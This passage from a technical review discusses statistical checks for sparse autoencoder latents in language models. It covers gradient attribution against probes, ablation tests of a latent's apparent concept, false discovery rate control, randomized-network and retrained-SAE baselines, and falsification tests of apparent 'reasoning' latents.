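In a paper from October 2026, Guo and colleagues examine the gap between association and intervention more closely. They focus on the first-order effect of an edit, which they call its attribution. A model's gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activations. Multiplying each rate by the edit's change to that entry and adding the products predicts the edit's effect, just as a curve's slope predicts its height a short distance away. The attribution is the average of this prediction over prompts. A single backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for all the entries, so a researcher can predict the effect of ablating any latent without ablating it.

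Correlations, rank tests and regression coefficients use only the activations that occur on real prompts and the outputs or labels that go with them. Guo and colleagues prove that such scores generally don't determine the attribution. Their example of activations that contain the same quantity twice shows why. Suppose both copies equal X on every prompt, and the output equals X too. The model could be computing any of these:

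- output = second copy
- output = first copy
- output = 5 × first copy − 4 × second copy

Raising only the first copy by 1 would change the output by 0, 1 or 5, depending on the model. All three models give identical data, so no score computed from those data can distinguish them. More prompts don't help if the copies never differ. The same problem arises whenever an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary across the prompts.

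In the experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the variation among the evaluation prompts, partly because the design compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. These groups had at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten directions, while the activations have thousands of entries. The population of possible prompts may vary in many more directions. Despite the theorem, anyone with access to the model can still learn the edit's effect by computing the model's gradients or running the intervention.

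Guo and colleagues tested whether this gap matters in practice on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, simple arithmetic and indirect object identification. They tested each latent's importance with a score that accounts for correlations between latents by treating them as jointly Gaussian, then applied BH within each task. This selected 756 latent-task pairs.

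For each pair, they fitted a probe, which is a regression of the output on the latent's score at the last token. The probe's slope predicts how much an intervention will change the output. They compared this prediction, and the one from the gradient, with the effects of real interventions on prompts they hadn't used to select the latents.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Sign of ablation effect correct, gradient | Sign of ablation effect correct, probe |
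|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35, partly because other activations rise and fall with the latent on real prompts. The probe's slope includes their influence, but steering does not change them. The slope also describes differences between whole prompts, and the output may respond quite differently to a small change within one prompt.

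The figures in the last column are below the 50% expected from coin flips, but this doesn't mean the probe usually gets the direction wrong, because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as an error. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero when a latent doesn't fire there. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the pairs had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction at or near zero. In Llama the share was only 4%, though there were just 23 pairs. Probes that average over all the tokens mostly avoid this problem but still overstate the effects overall.

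The gradient predicts the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, which is expected because it describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes. Larger steps are a more informative test. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still correctly predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that amount, the effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the prediction's size.

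An example from Guo and colleagues shows that ranking latents by importance score can be misleading. Gemma-2-9B gives the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changes that probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the second edit is only a quarter as large. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

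Sets of up to ten latents with large gradient-based attributions also had bigger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope, for every model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by importance score was less consistent, and on Gemma-2-2B the importance-score sets had bigger effects on average. BH limited only errors about association here, so these results are not a failure of BH.

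Attribution ranks latents but does not give an error rate. A researcher could use gradients on one set of prompts to choose a few dozen candidates, then ablate those on new prompts and apply e-BH. With fewer candidates to test, each would need a smaller e-value to be selected.

### How often ablation supports a latent's apparent meaning

Ablating a latent can harm a model's predictions without affecting the concept that the latent seems to represent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, also from October 2026, tests for effects specific to that concept in four SAEs trained on Pythia models.

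The study assigns each latent a concept, which is the next token most overrepresented when the latent fires. The latent's enrichment is how many times more common that token is when the latent fires than in the text as a whole, and a latent passes if its enrichment is above 4. To check this rule, the study tested four null candidates in each SAE: a random direction, a latent's direction with its entries shuffled, the same direction with added noise, and a latent that almost never fires. None of the 16 candidates passed.

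That result offers limited reassurance, because none of the 16 scored above 1.2, while the latents behind the noisy versions scored between 137 and 187. The paper acknowledges that this set of candidates "tests little". A harder test would use candidates that come close to passing.

The study then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and ablated them on separate text. It measured how much the model's prediction loss rose where the latent's concept was the next token and how much it rose elsewhere. The difference between the two increases, divided by its standard error, is a z-score. An ablation supported the latent if the z-score was above 1.96 and the loss on the concept increased. For each latent, the study also tested three controls on the same concept. These controls had similar firing rates and activation strengths but different concepts of their own.

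Of the 600 latents, 405 had enough occurrences of their concept and at least one suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of these latents and 0.5% of the controls, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a latent does in the model, but more than half of the strongly enriched latents failed the test.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because a selected latent had to pass one test, while its controls counted as supported only if most of them passed. With a single control per latent, the control rate was 2%, close to the 2.5% of true nulls that should exceed 1.96 by chance. This suggests that the test works roughly as intended.

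The study applies the 1.96 cutoff to each latent separately without correcting for the number of latents, but this makes little difference here. If all 405 nulls were true, about 10 latents would pass by chance, whereas 183 passed. By BH's estimate, at most about 5.5% of the 183 are false discoveries, so BH at 10% would have kept all of them. The same cutoff would be a serious problem if only 15 of the 405 latents had passed.

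The study couldn't test 191 of the 600 most enriched latents because their concepts were too rare in the test text. Counting them as failures would lower the rate of support from 45% to 31%. Of these 191 latents, 118, or nearly a fifth of all 600, shared one concept, the "send" in the surname "Townsend". That token appeared 140 times in the text used to measure enrichment, always in the same article, and never in the test text.

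A failed test may mean that the latent lacks the proposed effect or that the test missed it. To measure the test's sensitivity, the study also ablated directions that should matter for each concept according to the model's gradient. In the two SAEs for Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported 40% of the enriched latents, close to the overall figure. In the two for Pythia-410M, ablating the directions often harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions, in one case 93% of the time, so they couldn't serve as a check.

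After seeing a first set of results, the researchers changed several parts of the analysis, including how they defined concepts and carried out the ablation. They disclose these changes, and the first version gave a similar result of 46% against 7% for controls.

### What ablations leave open

A model can rely on a latent even though ablating it has no effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever at least one of two latents fires, and both fire on every relevant prompt. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so the null hypothesis of no interventional effect is true for each, but ablating both makes the model answer wrongly. The gradient may not reveal these latents either, because a small change to one of them leaves the output the same. If an SAE represents praise with 90 similar latents, each may have an effect too small to detect even though the model depends heavily on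 them as a group.

Ablating latents together can reveal such redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of latents. The 89 candidates in Khera's study form 3,916 pairs. For e-BH to select six pairs at a 5% false discovery rate, each would need an e-value of at least about 13,000. Grouping similar latents in advance keeps the number of tests manageable, as it does for knockoffs.

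Averaging over prompts can also hide an effect. If an ablation raises the probability of the right answer on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero. A researcher who suspects this can test the two kinds of prompt separately, as long as they don't use the test results to decide how to split the prompts.

Interventions can also make a latent seem more important than it is. Setting one latent to zero while its near-copies stay active can create a combination of activations that never occurs on real text. This may disrupt the model's later layers and change the output for reasons that have little to do with the latent's normal role. Using the latent's average value instead of zero may be less disruptive, although a latent that fires rarely almost never takes its average value either. Matched controls help show how much damage any edit of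 similar size would cause.

Results also depend on the type of intervention. Besides ablating latents, the null-controls study activated them where they were normally silent and checked whether this helped the model predict the concept. Of the 405 latents, 65% passed this activation test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Of the 183 that had passed the ablation test, 21 failed the activation test. The activation test had no matched controls, so its higher pass rate may partly reflect a more lenient test.

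The strength of an intervention can matter even more. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified an image classifier by removing half of the units in one layer, then swapped some of the remaining units' values between images in both the original and the simplified network. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. With the stronger swaps, the result also depended on the output measure. A simplified network's fidelity was 0.67 by one measure and 0.58 by another, with confidence ranges that didn't overlap.

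Ablating a latent may lower the log-probability of the right answer on every prompt without changing any of the language model's answers. A test based on log-probability would select the latent, while a test based on accuracy would not. Both results would be correct, so anyone who claims that the model uses a latent should specify the ablation, the output measure and the population of prompts.

Trying several ablations or output measures and reporting the most favorable result is another form of multiple testing. A researcher can correct for this by averaging a latent's e-values over every version of the test and passing the average to e-BH, because the average of e-values for the same null is always a valid e-value. The null is then that no version has an effect, so selecting the latent doesn't show which version has one.

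## Checks with randomised networks, retrained autoencoders and altered text

An FDR guarantee applies to repetitions of the study on new texts from the same population, with the same language model and SAE. It doesn't cover an untrained model, a retrained SAE or texts that express the same thing in other words. A latent can therefore be a true discovery and still mislead the analyst. An untrained model might contain an equally good latent, retraining the SAE might not produce the latent again, or the latent might respond to a word that merely tends to accompany the label.

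### What a random network already encodes

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it didn't correct for testing so many regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise with the language model BERT. The researchers randomised its weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over tokens. Some of the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentiment label at p < 0.05. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted sentiment with some success.

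The paper deliberately left these p-values uncorrected and expects BH or Bonferroni to remove such weak correlations. In a larger sample, a correction might not remove them. A random network turns each word into an arbitrary vector, but the vector is similar every time the word appears, so a review's average activations still depend on whether it contains "superb". The marginal null can therefore be false even though the network has learned nothing. The p-value for a correlation of 0.12 falls from about 0.04 with 300 texts to about 10⁻³³ with 10,000.

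As with the "keys" latent in GPT-2 small, the association is real, but it does not show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

### Testing against randomized networks

The paper proposes a test that compares the trained network with random ones.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and compute a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out texts.
2. Reset the weights to random values B times and apply the whole method to each random network, including training a new probe.
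3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and turn the count into a p-value with the same add-one rule as for shuffled labels.

The researchers used 100 random networks for each of three tasks, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01.

| What the probe predicts | Model and data | What the researchers randomized | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
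| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences | whole network | none |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | whole network | middle layers |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M, place names | everything after the word embeddings | final layers |

On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing but not significantly better than the random networks. This is weak evidence that BERT lacks a learned representation of sentiment, because the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and the test may have missed a modest difference. The simple explanation for the part-of-speech result is that a word's part of speech can often be identified from the word alone.

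For place names, the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers, the difference had a z-score of about 25. Because this test keeps the embeddings, it measures only what the layers after them add.

Applying the test to single latents is harder because each random network needs its own SAE, and latent 500 in one SAE does not correspond to latent 500 in another. The analyst can instead record the highest latent score in each random network. If the trained network were another random draw, the chance that any of its latents would outscore every latent in 20 random networks would be at most 1/21, or about 4.8%.

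### Random networks and random directions can look interpretable

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, with both trained weights and weights randomized in several ways (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They measured reconstruction error and auto-interpretability, which is how well an automatically written description of a latent predicts when that latent fires. In many settings, the SAEs for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. A likely reason is that random networks still distinguish words, and a latent for a single word is easy to describe. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

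*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later test that leaves the language model intact and randomises part of the SAE. Its baselines include one with random decoder directions that stay fixed during training, one with a frozen encoder, and one whose decoder directions can move only slightly. The table gives the paper's main scores, and higher is better.

| Measure | Randomized baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
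|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labels from single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were still only 3–8% behind when each prediction used five latents instead of one. In a separate synthetic task with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

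These results don't show that latents are uninformative. The baselines read the activations of a trained model, and training still adjusts much of each SAE. A latent with a random direction can have a real association with sentiment, and BH would be right to select it. But a list of selected latents is then little evidence that the SAE has found the units the model itself uses. An analyst who wants to claim this could run the same selection on an SAE with a frozen decoder and compare the results. (Plain random directions are easier to beat. None passed the enrichment rule in the null-controls study.)

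### How many latents return after retraining

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds have their latents in different orders, so comparing them requires a rule for matching latents. Most studies use the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

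*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) paired the latents one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, which was about 0.80 for SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M.

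The share of latents that match and the average cosine aren't directly comparable. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that 70% are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.33. However, Song and colleagues also report that about 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their SAEs were probably more consistent, and a more lenient measure can't explain the whole gap. Their SAEs had an eighth as many latents, and the researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

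Findings also conflict on the stability of TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations on each token. Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found them among the most stable of seven designs. The choice of k may explain part of the difference. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256. Stability at k = 64 and k = 128 generally rose with more training.

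Latents that fire rarely are less likely to return. Song and colleagues give these averages for one pair of TopK SAEs.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with the match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This is inconvenient for researchers who want to find latents for rare behaviors. They may also have only one public SAE, but they can still estimate which latents would reappear if it were retrained. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single training run predicted stability with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing rate alone.

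A latent that doesn't reappear after retraining isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents individually have little effect on reconstruction or prediction, but that groups of them often span a subspace that latents in other SAEs also span. For example, three perpendicular latents in one SAE and three in another can span the same three-dimensional space even though no pair has a cosine above 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.7 would count all of them as unmatched.

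Other matching rules can give different answers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalizes large weights to make SAEs more stable, and uses one strict matching rule and two looser ones. Under the strict rule, a latent counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder both match the same partner latent, with cosine similarities above 0.7.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. For example, one SAE might have a latent for praise that another SAE splits into two equally active latents with the same direction, one for praise of the acting and one for praise of the plot. Both new latents have a cosine of 1 with the original, but if the two never fire together, the activations of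 each have a similarity of only 0.71 with the original's. BH and knockoffs use only activations, so similarity of activations is a better guide than similarity of directions to whether an association will carry over from one SAE to another.

### An FDR guarantee covers one dictionary

Suppose BH selects 100 latents from SAE A at an FDR of 10%, and the researcher then trains SAE B with another seed. This doesn't affect the guarantee for A's list, but B's latents are different variables with their own null hypotheses. If a latent in B fires on nearly the same texts as a selected latent in A, it probably has a similar association with the label. Its conditional null may still differ, because B may contain a more informative latent that makes it redundant.

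Keeping only the selected latents that recur in B can raise the share of false discoveries. If 30 of the 100 selected latents recur, including all ten false discoveries, the false share rises from 10% to a third. This could happen because latents that fire often tend to recur whether or not they relate to the label. It is better to identify the recurring latents on unlabeled text first and then run BH on those alone. That filter does not use the labels, so BH's guarantee applies to the result under its usual conditions.

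Replicating the finding also requires testing B on new labeled texts. If a latent in A matches the original labels by chance, a near-copy in B will match them too.

Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much one statistic depends on the training seed. They trained five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, and compared how much the SAEs differed from one another on texts about families with how much they differed on texts about animals. The standard error of the difference between the topics was 0.0018 from sampling documents and 0.0038 from the training seeds. An interval based on documents alone would therefore have greatly understated how much the result could vary with other seeds. These figures don't apply directly to associations with a label, but BH p-values also ignore variation between seeds.

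### Trying to break "reasoning" latents

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered texts to test latents that seem to represent reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts from a collection of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 from ordinary web text, and cut each to 64 tokens. For each latent, they took its maximum activation in each text and computed Cohen's d, the standardised difference between the two groups' means. They chose the 100 latents with the highest d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The six models were from the Gemma and Llama families, had 2 to 12 billion parameters, and included a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

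In the main combinations, the selected latents had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043. With 1,000 texts per group, a d of 0.675 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 15, so such a latent would pass even a Bonferroni correction. It is less clear whether the latent responds to reasoning or to words like "wait" and "let", which are more common in reasoning texts.

Ma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why SAEs might favor such cues. Suppose a reasoning text adds a fixed cue of size 1 to the activations, plus normally distributed variation of the same total size spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 and perpendicular decoder directions, the best code shrinks every coefficient by 0.2 and sets the smaller ones to zero. This reduces the cue to 0.8 but leaves only about 1% of the squared size of the varied part. Real SAEs are more complicated,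 so the model shows only that a preference for sparse codes could be enough to produce latents for cues.

For each selected latent, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most, inserted a few into ordinary text and measured the change in activation. They tried several ways of inserting them and kept the largest effect. The table pools the 14 main combinations, with 100 latents in each.

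| Largest effect of the inserted words | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded at least weakly, depending on the combination. Keeping the largest of several effects makes positive results more likely, but chance is unlikely to explain the many large effects. Testing randomly chosen latents in the same way would help to interpret these percentages, since many latents unrelated to reasoning probably respond to single words too.

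The researchers then tried to find counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining latents in each combination, 248 in total. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each latent detects and wrote two kinds of text over up to ten rounds. One contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the latent above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The other paraphrased reasoning that had activated the latent, to try to reduce its activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

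The result of zero out of 248 partly reflects a very strict standard. A latent that responded correctly to 95% of ordinary texts could still fail, because a few exceptions were enough to rule it out. Testing latents with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text, in the same way would show whether any latent can pass. The study is good evidence that large differences in activation don't identify latents specific to reasoning. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents or that some latents mix reasoning with verbal cues.

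The steering results are less convincing. Amplifying the top-ranked latent in Gemma-3-12B reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Random guessing among its four options would give 25%, so the edit probably disrupted the model's answers in general, and the drop is weak evidence about whether the latent represents reasoning. The abstract nevertheless describes the changes from steering as minimal, and the lay summary of the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, also claims little effect on benchmark performance.

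Changing the data affects the results of other interpretability methods too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that resampling the data or paraphrasing the prompts often gave very different circuits (the groups of components responsible for a behaviour). In the GPT-2 audit, changing the random seed for the prompts likewise changed the top-ranked latent.

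### A design that combines the checks

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that certain SAE latents represent sentiment in a trained language model. The SAE has 32,768 latents, and the researcher has 4,000 labeled film reviews, 2,000 labeled restaurant reviews and plenty of unlabeled text. The researcher fixes every cutoff in advance. The counts below are hypothetical.

1. **Retrain the SAE.** The researcher trains a second SAE with another seed and compares activations on unlabeled text. Only the 10,000 latents with a close match in the second SAE go forward.
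2. **Test the latents and shuffle the labels.** BH at 10% selects 200 of the 10,000 on the film reviews. The researcher then shuffles the labels across reviews 1,000 times and repeats the analysis each time. BH should select anything in no more than about 100 of the shuffles.
3. **Randomize the network.** The researcher trains an SAE on each of 20 random networks and records how well its best latent predicts the film labels. The highest AUC is 0.66, and 40 of the 200 latents exceed it. The random networks' SAEs skip the matching step, which leaves them more candidates and makes the comparison stricter.
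4. **Change the dataset.** The researcher tests the 40 latents on the restaurant reviews, looking only for associations in the same direction as before. BH at 10% selects 25.

The 10% FDR for the 200 latents doesn't carry over to the 40, because the comparison with random networks used the film labels again. The restaurant reviews weren't used to choose the 40, so applying BH to tests on those reviews can control the FDR for the final list. The null hypothesis for each latent is that it is unrelated to sentiment in restaurant reviews.

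| Check | False conclusion it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The list is too long to be chance, when faulty code or invalid p-values produced it | any real association, including one due to a confound |
| Random networks | The model learned to represent sentiment, when latents for single words predict it just as well | a learned latent for some other property of positive film reviews |
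| Second SAE | The latents are a stable part of how the model works, when they depend on the training seed | a latent for a common but irrelevant cue |
| Restaurant reviews | The latents track sentiment, when they track the vocabulary of film criticism | a cue that both kinds of review share, such as "superb" |

A random split of the film reviews couldn't replace the restaurant reviews, because both halves would share the same vocabulary. Some cues, such as the word "superb", are common to both kinds of review. To test for these, the researcher can insert them into neutral texts and paraphrase positive reviews without them, as Ma and colleagues did for reasoning. None of these checks tests the interventional null, so a claim that the model uses the 25 latents would also require ablations.

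The random networks take the most compute because the researcher must train a separate SAE for each one. A first step that takes less compute is to compare the latents with a classifier whose only input is which words each review contains. If the classifier predicts sentiment as well as the latents do, the researcher has little reason to think the model has learned sentiment.
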